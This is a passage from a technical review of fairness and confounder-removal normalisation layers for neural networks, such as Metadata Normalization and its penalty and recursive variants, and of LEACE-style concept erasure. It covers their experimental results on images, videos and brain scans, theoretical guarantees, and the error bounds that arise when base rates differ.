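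Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the squared distance correlation between the features and the metadata variable. Lu and colleagues computed this correlation within each class and averaged the two results. All figures are means over 100 runs.

| Network | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 94.1 / 0.399 | 94.1 / 0.464 | 94.1 / 0.479 |
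| Batch normalisation | 93.2 / 0.331 | 93.5 / 0.289 | 93.6 / 0.273 |
| Metadata Normalization near the end only | 90.7 / 0.189 | 86.7 / 0.043 | 82.4 / 0.028 |
| Metadata Normalization near the end and after convolutions | 89.5 / 0.181 | 82.8 / 0.017 | 83.4 / 0.003 |

The ordinary network came close to the highest accuracy possible using both clues, and batch normalisation hardly changed this. With the largest batch, Metadata Normalization at several depths brought accuracy down to the highest level possible without the clue tied to the metadata variable, and left almost no dependence on that variable. With batches of 200, accuracy was still 6.2 points above that level, compared with 10.8 for the ordinary network, so the layer removed less than half of the excess.

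A batch of 2,000 is as large as the entire dataset, so the batch approximation is exact or nearly exact. The result shows that the method works when the regression is accurate. However, few image datasets fit into one batch, so the figures for batches of 200 are closer to normal practice.

### Faces, videos and brain scans

Lu and colleagues then tested the layer on 1,253 photographs of faces, each labelled with one of six skin types. The task was to tell women from men. They started from a network trained on a large general image collection and used batches of 250 images, about a quarter of the training set.

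Accuracy for the darkest skin type rose from 87.6% without normalisation to 91.0% with the layer at two depths, while batch normalisation reached 88.5%. Accuracy for the lightest type rose from 95.2% to 96.2%, so the difference between the two shrank from 7.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Average accuracy did not fall in any of the six categories. The effect on the features was less consistent, as their squared distance correlation with skin type fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for women but rose from 0.05 to 0.08 for men.

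The action recognition test used about 481,000 training videos. Networks often recognise an action from its setting instead of the movement, so the test used the 50 most common scenes as metadata. The squared distance correlation between features and scene fell from 0.307 to 0.182, but mean average precision across all the actions also fell, from 42.4% to 40.3%. Batch normalisation did worse on both measures, with 0.335 and 39.7%.

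Part of this loss may be harmless, because a network that stops exploiting the scene should score lower on videos where the scene reveals the action. But the scene can also be legitimate evidence of the action, and Lu and colleagues did not test the network on actions in unfamiliar settings, where relying less on the scene should help. The estimates were probably also poor, because even if the 50 scenes were equally represented, a batch of 256 would contain only about five videos of each.

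The fourth experiment used brain scans from three studies. The network had to sort people into four categories: healthy controls, people with HIV, people with mild cognitive impairment, and people with a cognitive disorder caused by HIV. One study had no HIV patients and another had nobody with cognitive impairment, so recognising which study a scan came from helped with the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues used the study as metadata and tested on people from the only study that covered all four categories. The first five rows give recall in percent.

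| | Batch normalisation | Metadata Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 9.6 | 41.7 |
| HIV | 62.2 | 32.4 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 54.6 | 73.7 |
| HIV-associated cognitive disorder | 55.9 | 42.0 |
| Average of the four | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| Squared distance correlation with the study | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The features depended much less on the study, but average recall rose by only 1.9 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The errors mostly shifted between categories. Based on the reported percentages, the network recognised about 50 more of the 156 controls, but 11 fewer of the 37 people with HIV and about 20 fewer of the 145 with the HIV-associated disorder. Lu and colleagues emphasise that recall became more even across the categories (its standard deviation fell from 25.2 to 18.1 points), but the network would be less useful to a clinic looking for HIV.

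### Coefficients that training adjusts

In *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), three of whom had worked on the original layer, aimed to remove its dependence on large batches. They list other problems with the layer: calculating the coefficients slows training, the layer works differently in training and deployment, and it does not suit networks that learn from one example at a time.

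Their version treats β as a set of adjustable weights, which can gradually learn from all the batches. In principle, training minimises

prediction loss + λ · ‖f − Xβ‖²

The added term is the regression's squared error, so it is not a fairness penalty. If training adjusted everything at once to minimise this sum, the network could lower the added term by making its features easier to predict from the metadata, which is the opposite of the aim. The published procedure avoids this by alternating between two updates:

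1. It holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts β to reduce the regression error.
2. It holds β fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the prediction loss.

The weight λ is then no longer needed, and each update has its own learning rate (step size). Once training ends, β stays fixed and the layer works as it did before.

A possible weakness of this procedure is that a group mean could keep growing. While β is fixed, the network can reduce its loss by raising a feature for one group. The next update of β subtracts some of the increase, and then the network can raise the feature again. Ioffe and Szegedy's example of a constant that keeps growing works in the same way. Vento and colleagues place layer normalisation before their layer to stabilise its inputs, which would also limit such growth.

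They report consistent results on the artificial task at every batch size they tried, including 200. They also ran tests on 1,262 brain scans from the same three studies, this time with age, sex and study as metadata. The table gives average accuracy over the four categories, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Batch of 20 | Batch of 80 | Batch of 160 | Batch of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
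| No normalisation | 48.8 | 49.7 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 26.5 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| Metadata Normalization | 41.2 | 41.2 | 45.6 | 46.2 |
| Penalty version | 51.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 51.9 |

The penalty version was the most accurate at every batch size, and its accuracy hardly varied. It beat the original layer by the most (10.1 points) at the smallest batch size, as expected if it solves the batch problem. However, the paper mentions the extra layer normalisation only for the penalty version, so some of the gain could come from that.

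The penalty version was not clearly better than the original layer at removing the metadata. Its outputs were less correlated with age at all four batch sizes, but depended more on the study at three of them. With batches of 20, for example, the squared distance correlation with the study was 0.155, compared with 0.132 for the original layer. Adversarial training, applied here to the features, gave the lowest dependence on the study at batches of 20 and 240, but its accuracy was close to chance.

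### A regression that updates with each new person

Both versions can run into trouble when data arrive over many years. The original layer needs the metadata of the whole training set before training starts. The penalty version does not, but *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found it hard to tune, with results that varied a lot between runs. The paper is about continual learning, where a network trains on successive stages of data and should not forget the earlier ones.

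Their recursive version updates the regression whenever a new person arrives. Let z be the person's feature value, x their metadata and P the current estimate of (XᵀX)⁻¹. The layer computes

e = z − xᵀβ

K = Px / (1 + xᵀPx)

and then updates

β ← β + Ke

P ← P − KxᵀP

Here e is the error of the current prediction, and K determines how far the coefficients move to correct it. With one column per group, this amounts to keeping a running mean for each group, ignoring the starting values and a small stabilising term. If the layer has seen the values 2, 4 and 6 from group A, its coefficient for A is 4. If the next person from group A has the value 8, the error is 4 and K is 1/4, so the coefficient becomes 5. The layer can also process a whole batch in one step. As before, it includes the label in the regression.

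The layer counts each group's members as they arrive, so an unbalanced batch does not distort the coefficients. But the running totals include features that the network computed with older weights. Shah and colleagues report that this approximation is reliable in practice.

They repeated the artificial task with 2,048 images and much smaller batches. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy was from the 83.3% ceiling over 100 runs. The ordinary network was about 10.5 points away at every batch size.

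| Version | Batch of 2 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.13 | 4.93 | 3.21 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Penalty | 4.65 | 3.49 | 1.85 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| Recursive | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

The recursive version was much better with small batches, though it was the furthest from the ceiling at a batch size of 256. The penalty version depended on batch size here, although Vento and colleagues had found with larger batches that it did not.

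With batches of two, the original layer made its features depend more on the metadata variable. The squared distance correlation between them was 0.98 in one class and 1.00 in the other, compared with about 0.4 for the ordinary network. The batch approximation is probably the cause. When it makes the coefficients badly wrong, subtracting Xβ adds a large multiple of the metadata to the feature instead of removing the metadata's effect.

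In a continual version of the task, the strengths of both clues changed over five stages. After the last stage, the ordinary network's accuracy differed from each stage's ceiling by an average of 28 points. The average difference was 13 points for the original layer with a separate network for each stage, 5 for the penalty version and 2 for the recursive version.

The results on real images are less clear. Shah and colleagues divided 10,015 images of skin lesions into five stages with different age distributions and trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, to recognise seven diagnoses. With the recursive layer just before the output, the squared distance correlation with age fell from 0.086 to 0.048, and accuracy fell from 71.0% to 69.2%. Adding the layer to every block as well reduced accuracy to between 53% and 55%. PackNet, a continual learning method that does not use age,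 reached a correlation of 0.047 with an accuracy of 68.5%, which makes it hard to credit the lower correlation to the regression alone.

They also ran an ordinary, single-stage test with 10,686 brain scans of children aged about 9 or 10. The network had to predict each child's sex, and the metadata variable was a score for pubertal development, which is higher on average in girls of this age. Each batch had 128 scans.

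| Version | Accuracy (%) | Squared distance correlation, boys | Squared distance correlation, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 86.9 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Original | 87.6 | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Penalty | 86.4 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Recursive | 85.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The original layer more than doubled the features' dependence on puberty, so it fails with small batches on real data as well as artificial data. The recursive version reduced the dependence for both sexes and was similarly accurate for boys and girls, but it lost 1.8 points of accuracy overall. The penalty version lost less accuracy, and its dependence was lower for boys and only slightly higher for girls, but it was about 4 points more accurate for one sex than for the other.

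### Regressing before or after training

A simpler option is to regress the metadata out of the network's inputs and leave the network unchanged. Shah and colleagues did this to the children's scans by removing the linear effect of puberty from the brightness at each position. The features of a network trained on these images depended on puberty slightly more than those of the ordinary network, with squared distance correlations of 0.017 for boys and 0.024 for girls. A network can combine many positions in non-linear ways, so removing the linear effect from each position separately does not guarantee that its features will be independent of puberty.

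The regression could also come after training. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves that this usually leaves some of the bias in place. The proof assumes that the average outcome is the sum of an effect of the image and an effect of a covariate such as age. A network given only the image learns the image's effect plus the best estimate of age's effect that can be made from the image. Regressing age out of the network's predictions removes only the part of this estimate that true age explains.

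Suppose two people are both 60, but one has a brain that looks 70. The regression subtracts the same amount from both predictions because the two people are the same age. The person with the older-looking brain still gets the prediction of someone older, even if looking old for one's age is unrelated to the outcome.

Residualisation during training should do better. Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove that, among all predictions uncorrelated with every function of the covariate, the one with the smallest squared error does not contain this leftover bias. With an exact regression just before the output, looking old for one's age would help to predict the outcome only if the two were really connected, so training would not otherwise favour keeping it. This argument applies to the ideal case, and Pfeuffer and colleagues did not test Metadata Normalization or its penalty version.

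Researchers tested residualisation after training in a study that predicted high alcohol consumption from brain scans. They resampled the training data so that age was strongly linked to consumption, then tested on data without this link. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.702 when its training data were balanced by age, but only 0.614 with the age-linked data. Regressing age out of the trained features and refitting the last layer raised this to 0.624, a difference smaller than the variation between test folds.

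The paper's own method keeps the features and adds age as a separate variable when it refits the last layer, using data the rest of the network was not trained on. It then averages each person's prediction over the ages in the training data. This reached 0.686, recovering about four fifths of the loss.

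## What equal means and variances guarantee

Group-wise standardisation gives every feature the same mean and variance in every group, while residualisation equalises only the means. Equal means prevent any linear predictor from distinguishing the groups, in a sense that a theorem makes precise. But most networks have non-linear layers after the normalisation, and equal variances do little to stop those layers from distinguishing the groups.

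### The linear guarantee

The theorem comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to remove one attribute from features that a network has already learned. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that two statements are equivalent:

- All groups have the same mean feature vector.
- No linear predictor of the group has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss.

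A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A constant predictor gives the same answer for everyone, such as "a 60% chance of group A". A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The squared error is convex, and so is the log loss, which most classifiers train on.

The proof that equal means are enough is short. Take any linear predictor w·x + b. Its average prediction in group g is w·μ(g) + b, so convexity gives

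average loss in group g ≥ loss from predicting w·μ(g) + b for everyone in g

If every group has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss from predicting the constant w·μ + b for everyone, so this constant does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference in means to the best constant predictor lowers the log loss.

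LEACE is also the name of the paper's method for making the means equal. For two groups, it removes a single direction, chosen so that the features change as little as possible. It applies the same formula to everyone, so it can be used on a new person whose group is unknown. But the running example has only one feature, and so only one direction to remove, so LEACE would give all eight people the value 3.75. Group-wise standardisation keeps the differences within each group because it uses a different formula for each group.

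### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

Equal means also constrain a classifier that predicts the true label. If its last layer is linear, it gives every group the same average score. But decisions depend on how many people score above a cut-off, and that can still differ. Take one feature with these values:

- In group A, half the people have −1 and half have 1.
- In group B, 80% have −0.5 and 20% have 2.

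Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier that uses this feature as its score and accepts everyone above 0 would accept 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which is a demographic parity gap of 0.30.

Equal variances do limit the gap when the cut-off is far from the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + t²) of a group can score t or more standard deviations above its mean. If both groups' scores have the same mean and standard deviation, the gap at a cut-off t standard deviations above the mean is at most 0.5 for t = 1, 0.2 for t = 2 and 0.1 for t = 3. There is no useful limit when the cut-off equals the mean.

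An experiment by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues shows that features with equal group means can still produce different fairness gaps. They used BERT, a language model, to turn short biographies into features, and predicted each person's profession from these. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men, combined over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158, although the features still had equal means for women and men. Fairness layers are more like the refitted case, because the later layers train with the normalisation in place.

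Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), in *FairSSL*, give a bound that includes what equal means leave out. FairSSL trains features on combinations of data such as audio and video. Their bound is for a classifier that computes a linear score w·x and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function. Write p(g) for the average predicted probability in group g, and v(g) for the average distance between a person's score and the group's mean score. Then

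|p(A) − p(B)| ≤ ¼ · (|w·(μ(A) − μ(B))| + v(A) + v(B))

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. FairNorm's bound has the same form and rests on the same argument.

Equal means remove only the first term. In the example above, with a weight of 1, the average distances are 1 and 0.8, so the bound is 0.45. The average probabilities are 0.50 and 0.48, even though the acceptance rates differ by 0.30. With a weight of 10, the classifier is much more confident, and the average probabilities also differ by about 0.30. The bound is then 4.5, which is useless because the difference cannot exceed 1.

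The same argument also limits the gap between groups' average predicted probabilities for people with a positive true label. The relevant means are then the group means among those people, and a layer that matches the groups' overall means does not make these equal.

When the means match, the bound is zero only if everyone gets the same score. Something similar may have happened in one of the FairSSL tests, which predicted depression from video diaries. One version seems to have labelled everyone as depressed. It gave women and men exactly the same rate of positive predictions, its recall was 100%, and its precision was 58%, which is also the share of videos in the dataset labelled as depressed.

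### Clues in combinations of features

As in the whitening example, a combination of features can identify the group even if each feature looks the same in both groups. A simpler case has two equally common points in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Points (x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| Mean of each feature | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each feature | 1 | 1 |
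| x₁ + x₂ | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Absolute value of x₁ + x₂ | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

The absolute value of the sum separates the groups perfectly, and a network can compute it with two ReLU units:

|x₁ + x₂| = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

A single hidden layer after the normalisation can therefore recover everyone's group. Group-wise standardisation would not change these points, because each feature already has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups.

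Even a linear score with a cut-off does better than guessing here. The rule "x₁ + x₂ above 1 means A" is right for three of the four points. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong decisions is not a convex loss.

### What matching covariances adds

In this example, the covariance of the two features is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the linear theorem to cover differences in covariance. If the groups have the same average for every product of up to N features, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant under a convex loss. The case N = 1 is the linear guarantee, and N = 2 requires equal means and equal covariance matrices.

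Equal means and variances fall between these two cases. They rule out predictors that sum a separate quadratic function of each feature, because the average of such a predictor depends only on means and variances, but they still allow predictors that multiply features together, such as x₁x₂ in the table.

Equal covariances give every linear score the same variance in both groups, so the limit from Cantelli's inequality applies to any linear classifier. With equal variances alone, the limit applies only to scores based on a single feature.

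Whitening each group separately makes the covariances equal if each group varies in every direction. This condition fails in the table, where group A lies on one diagonal and group B on the other. Whitening can rescale each diagonal but cannot create variation across it, so the groups remain separate. The condition also fails whenever a group has fewer people in the batch than there are features. Eleven people, the average group size in DAID's batches, can vary in at most ten directions, even if the network has hundreds of features.

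Groups with equal covariances can still differ in other ways. The earlier example, with values of −1 and 1 in group A and −0.5 and 2 in group B, has only one feature, so equal variances mean equal covariance matrices. But the average of x³ is 0 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so a cubic predictor can tell the groups apart.

Matching means and covariances may still be useful because networks tend to learn simple statistics first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks treated the edited images as members of the other class. Quirke and Belrose later trained networks to classify images after LEACE had removed the differences in class means. This made the classes harder to learn for every type of network they tried, and widening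 the networks beyond about 1,000 neurons did not help. If the same holds for demographic groups, equal means would make group membership harder for later layers to learn, but not impossible.

### Where to put the layer

A normalisation layer can go before or after the activation function. If it goes before, the activation can make the groups' means unequal again, even when their variances are equal. For example, if half of group A have the value −1 and half have 1, while 80% of group B have −0.5 and 20% have 2, both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. ReLU changes the negative values to 0, which raises the mean to 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

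The shift parameter β can make this gap larger even if both groups share it. With β = 0.5, the means after ReLU are 0.75 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Equal variances still limit the gap. If a feature has mean 0, its positive and negative values contribute equally to its average absolute value, so its mean after ReLU is half that average. With a variance of 1, this is at most 0.5. The gap between two groups is therefore at most half a standard deviation, and a shared shift cannot raise this limit.

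Placing the layer after the activation avoids this problem for the next linear step. The best position for the linear guarantee is therefore between the last activation and the output layer, where equal means give every group the same average score. If the layer comes earlier, later activations can bring group differences back.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues dealt with this in language models by erasing the attribute at every layer in sequence. Lu and colleagues got their best results on the artificial task when they applied Metadata Normalization at several depths. The example with four points shows why repeating the correction helps. The two ReLU units output (2, 0) and (0, 2) for the people in group A, and (0, 0) for everyone in group B, so the sum of the two outputs is 2 in group A and 0 in group B. Standardising each group separately after these units changes A's outputs to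 (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and leaves B's at (0, 0), so the sum becomes 0 for everyone.

But the difference between the two outputs is 2 or −2 in group A and 0 in group B, so another pair of ReLU units could recover the group. Repeating the normalisation layer means the network has to recover the group each time. If the last normalisation comes directly before the output, the network has no hidden units left to do this.

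### How subtracting group means can reveal the group

Subtracting group means can also add information about the group. Suppose a feature is 1 for 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and 0 for everyone else. If the groups are equally large, the best guess of someone's group from this feature is right 55% of the time. After the layer subtracts the group means, the values are −0.5 and 0.5 in group A, and −0.4 and 0.6 in group B. Both means are now 0, but each value occurs in only one group, so the feature reveals everyone's group.

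*Oracle LEACE*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns about this effect. Oracle LEACE is a version of the method that uses each person's true group. It residualises the data on group membership and adds a constant to preserve the overall mean. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on the resulting data often recovered the attribute better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information this way because it applies the same transformation to everyone.

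Quirke and Belrose found the same effect with a method that transforms each class differently so that all classes have equal means and covariances. They point out that pixel values have a fixed range, such as 0 to 255, and that the method gives each class its own recognisable range. They measured how hard the classes were to learn by the area under the learning curve, where lower means easier. For a simple feedforward network, the method made the classes harder to learn, as intended, and the area rose from 7.14 to 11.41. But for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it made them much easier to learn, and the area fell from 5.09 to 1.67.

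The risk for a fairness layer is probably smaller. Those networks were trained to predict the attribute that the method had removed, whereas a fairness model is trained to predict the true label, so recognising the group helps only if group membership helps to predict that label. Group statistics also change from batch to batch during training, which should make the exact values that identify a group less consistent.

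The risk is likely to be greatest directly after a ReLU, because ReLU gives many people a value of exactly 0. Group-wise standardisation turns these zeros into −μ(g)/σ(g), which is a different number for each group. If standardisation comes before the ReLU, exact ties are rare, and the ReLU then removes some of the differences by setting all negative values to 0.

This suggests placing the normalisation differently in different parts of the network. Directly before the output layer, it makes sense to normalise after the activation, because the remaining linear layer cannot turn the group-specific values into a difference in average scores. In the middle of the network, where later layers are non-linear, normalising before the activation may be safer, even though it allows a small gap to return.

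### Testing for leftover group information

The usual test for leftover information is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the group from a network's features. A linear probe is a poor test of these layers because, by the theorem, if the group means are exactly equal on a dataset, a linear probe fully trained on that dataset gives everyone in it the same score, however much non-linear information remains.

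In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this can be. They took features of celebrity photographs from four large image models, used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones, and then tried to recover the attributes in three ways. The figures are averages over 85 pairs of attributes, with ranges across the four models.

| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
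| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new photographs | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The small rise in the second row comes from estimation error, because means that are equal in one sample are only roughly equal in another. The third row shows that most of the information remained in non-linear form. These models had finished training before the erasure, so the amount remaining might differ in a network that trains with a normalisation layer.

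The probe should also be tested among people with the same true label. A study by He and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. One method in the study subtracts the mean difference between patients with and without a tube, as residualisation does. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made it easier for a small neural network to detect the tube. Its AUC was between 0.066 and 0.142 higher than with the untouched features, depending on the image model. Collapsed lungs are much more common among patients with tubes, so the subtraction also shifts features that merely reflect the diagnosis, which creates a new difference between patients with the same diagnosis.

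*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses both kinds of check: a ReLU network probe and separate linear probes within each task class. It finds that a low score on an overall linear probe does not generally mean a low score within each class, and it does not claim complete removal.

Dependence can also be measured directly, without training a probe. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Its calculation follows the first three steps for squared distance correlation, but the two tables hold similarities instead of distances. One table records how similar each pair's features are, and the other has 1 for pairs from the same group and 0 for all others.

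The value of HSIC depends on how similarity between two people is defined. If it is the sum of the products of their features, HSIC is exactly 0 in the four-point example, because this version detects only differences in means. A Gaussian similarity, exp(−d²/2) for two people at distance d, gives 0.09. In a whole population, the Gaussian version is 0 only if the features and the group are independent.

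Even if a non-linear probe fails to find the group, the information may remain, because a better probe might succeed. Akbari and colleagues report that suitable classifiers could partly recover attributes even after earlier non-linear erasure methods had been applied. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also describes the guarantees of existing non-linear methods as limited.

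In principle, matching the groups' entire distributions would close the remaining gaps. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects features onto fewer dimensions so that the groups' distributions match more closely. In some settings, this reduced probes' accuracy to nearly random. The attribute became steadily harder to recover with fewer dimensions, but removing dimensions can also discard useful information.

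## The assumption the layer builds in, and its cost when base rates differ

Even a layer that hid every group difference could do harm, because some of those differences may be real and relevant to the task. Group-wise standardisation assumes that differences between groups in a feature's average and spread contain nothing the model should use, and it has no way to test this. The assumption is an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions before the model is trained on any data.

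A simple model of measurement shows when this is right. Suppose that each person has a trait t that matters for the task, and that the feature x records it as

x = a(g) · t + b(g)

Here a(g) is a positive number that scales the values of group g, and b(g) shifts them. If t has the same mean and variance in every group, group-wise standardisation removes a(g) and b(g) and leaves everyone with a standardised value of t. If the mean or variance of t differs between groups, the layer removes that difference too. The features alone are not enough to tell which case applies, because a group with values twice as high might have twice as much of the trait or a scanner that reads double.

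The assumption is plausible when the group affects only the measurement. Two hospitals may treat similar patients but set the brightness and contrast of their scanners differently. Photographs of one group may be taken in darker rooms, or managers may give one group lower ratings for the same work. But it is false when the trait being measured differs between the groups. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a feature that responds to tumours should have a higher average for women.

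### The same numbers with two explanations

In the running example, group A has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and group B has 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose first that A's scanner reads double the true value and that people are ill if their true value is at least 3. The ill people are the 6 and 8 in A and the 3 and 4 in B. The best single cut-off on the raw values is 3, which makes one error because it classes the healthy 4 in A as ill. After group-wise standardisation, a cut-off of 0 makes no errors.

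Now suppose that the scanners agree and that everyone with a raw value of 4 or more has a positive label. The base rates are 75% in A and 25% in B. A raw cut-off of 4 classifies everyone correctly. After standardisation, both groups have the values −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so no single cut-off can classify everyone correctly.

| | Raw cut-off of 4 | Top one of each group | Top two of each group | Top three of each group |
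|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the two error rates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each of the three cut-offs makes two errors in eight, and accepting everyone or no one makes four. More complicated rules do no better than the cut-offs. At both −0.45 and 0.45, the person from A has a positive label and the person from B has a negative one, so any rule that uses only the standardised value misclassifies one person at each value. The layer has closed the demographic parity gap, but the classifier, which was perfect and had no equalised odds gap, now makes errors that are distributed unequally between the groups.

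### The lower bound on errors

The sum of 0.50 is also the difference between the base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier with demographic parity can do better:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ | base rate of A − base rate of B |

The proof starts within a single group, where the classifier's positive rate can differ from the base rate by at most the error rate. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same positive rate p. In the example, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |0.75 − p| + |p − 0.25|, which is never below 0.50.

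The theorem assumes two groups, a yes-or-no label and exact demographic parity. It holds for any network and any amount of data, including classifiers that take each person's group as an input. If a parity gap remains, the bound falls by the size of that gap. In a longer version with the same title, Zhao and Gordon (2022) constructed a randomised classifier that reaches the bound when the best unconstrained classifiers are available. They also showed how to use a linear program to compute the bound for more than two groups.

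The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If group A made up 90% of the population, accepting the top three quarters of each group would give an overall error rate of 5%, but half of group B would get the wrong result. Ordinary training minimises the overall error, so it would favour this solution.

A normalisation layer does not guarantee demographic parity, so the bound on wrong decisions may not apply in full. But the first step of the proof also works for numerical scores, because the gap between a group's average label and its average score cannot exceed the group's average absolute error. If the layer sits directly before a linear output, and the network uses that output as its score without a sigmoid, both groups have the same average score. The two groups' average absolute errors must then add up to at least the difference in base rates.

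The bound is a minimum for the total error, not an estimate of how much error the fairness method adds. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on Adult, where the base rates of men and women differ by 0.197. Without adversarial training, the two groups' error rates added up to 0.275 and the demographic parity gap was 0.189. A fairly strong adversarial penalty cut the gap to 0.032 and raised the sum to only 0.295. A penalty ten times stronger raised the sum to 0.360 but reduced the gap only to 0.028. When even an unconstrained network makes many mistakes on a task, it may be possible to remove most of the parity gap with little added error.

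Zhao and Gordon also proved a result in favour of matching the groups. The groups' error rates must be close if the features have the same distribution in both groups, the labels contain little noise, and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both. In the running example, the layer breaks the last condition. A cut-off of 4 was right for everyone before standardisation, but afterwards the correct rule accepts three people in A and only one in B.

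### Test scores corrected for age

Psychologists face a similar choice with screening tests for cognitive impairment. Older people tend to score lower, so clinicians often convert raw scores into z-scores. They subtract the average score of unimpaired people of the same age and education, then divide by that group's standard deviation.

González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores*, examined whether demographic correction improves classification. The correction keeps the ranking of people within each demographic group, so it affects accuracy only by changing how people from different groups compare. That can make the test less accurate, because age lowers scores but also raises the risk of impairment, so removing its effect discards useful information.

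They give conditions under which raw scores classify more accurately. The main condition is that, in the groups whose unimpaired members most often fall below the cut-off, people who score exactly at the cut-off are also more likely to be impaired than people with the same score in other groups. They found evidence that raw scores were more accurate in a dataset of results from the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common screening test.

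The z-score uses the mean and standard deviation of unimpaired people only, so a higher rate of impairment among older people does not change them. Group-wise standardisation uses everyone in the group, so the group's base rate also affects the mean that the layer subtracts.

### Matching groups within each true label

The effect of the base rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a positive label raises a feature by c, and that being in group A raises it by d for reasons unrelated to the task. Then

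μ(A) − μ(B) = d + c · (base rate of A − base rate of B)

The layer should remove only d, but subtracting the group means removes both terms. With c = 4, d = 2 and base rates of 75% and 25%, people in A start 2 points above people in B with the same label. The subtraction reverses this bias, leaving people in A 2 points below.

Class-conditional alignment avoids this, because it matches groups only within each true label. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proved that if the features have the same distribution in both groups within each label, every classifier that uses only these features satisfies equalised odds. The positive rates can still differ:

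demographic parity gap = | base rate of A − base rate of B | × | true positive rate − false positive rate |

For a perfect classifier, this gap equals the difference in base rates, so the lower bound on its errors is zero.

Their own method applies adversarial training to the features, with one adversary for people with positive labels and another for people with negative labels. On balanced data, it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy.

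A normalisation layer cannot copy this directly, because it would need the true label of every new person. If the layer used labels only in training, shifting each person's features by an amount that depended on the label, the features would reveal the label. Later layers would learn to rely on that shift, which would be missing at deployment.

Metadata Normalization avoids this by including the label in its regression and subtracting only the group's part. Another option is to balance the training data so that every group has the same base rate, as Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* This should help a normalisation layer because, with equal base rates, the second term in the formula above disappears and the group means differ only by d. In the example, batches with 50% positive labels in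 each group would have means of 4 points and 2 points (if people in B with negative labels have the value 0). Subtracting these means at deployment would remove exactly the unwanted 2-point difference, and the layer would need each person's group but not their label. This works only if a positive label raises the feature by the same amount in both groups.

### FairReL

A penalty can also use labels during training and be dropped at deployment, as in FairReL, the deepfake detector that Lu, Li and colleagues introduced in August 2026. FairReL starts from CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, and splits each weight matrix in the attention layers into two parts. The larger part holds the strongest directions of the original matrix and stays frozen. Training adjusts only the final classifier and the smaller part, which has a single direction.

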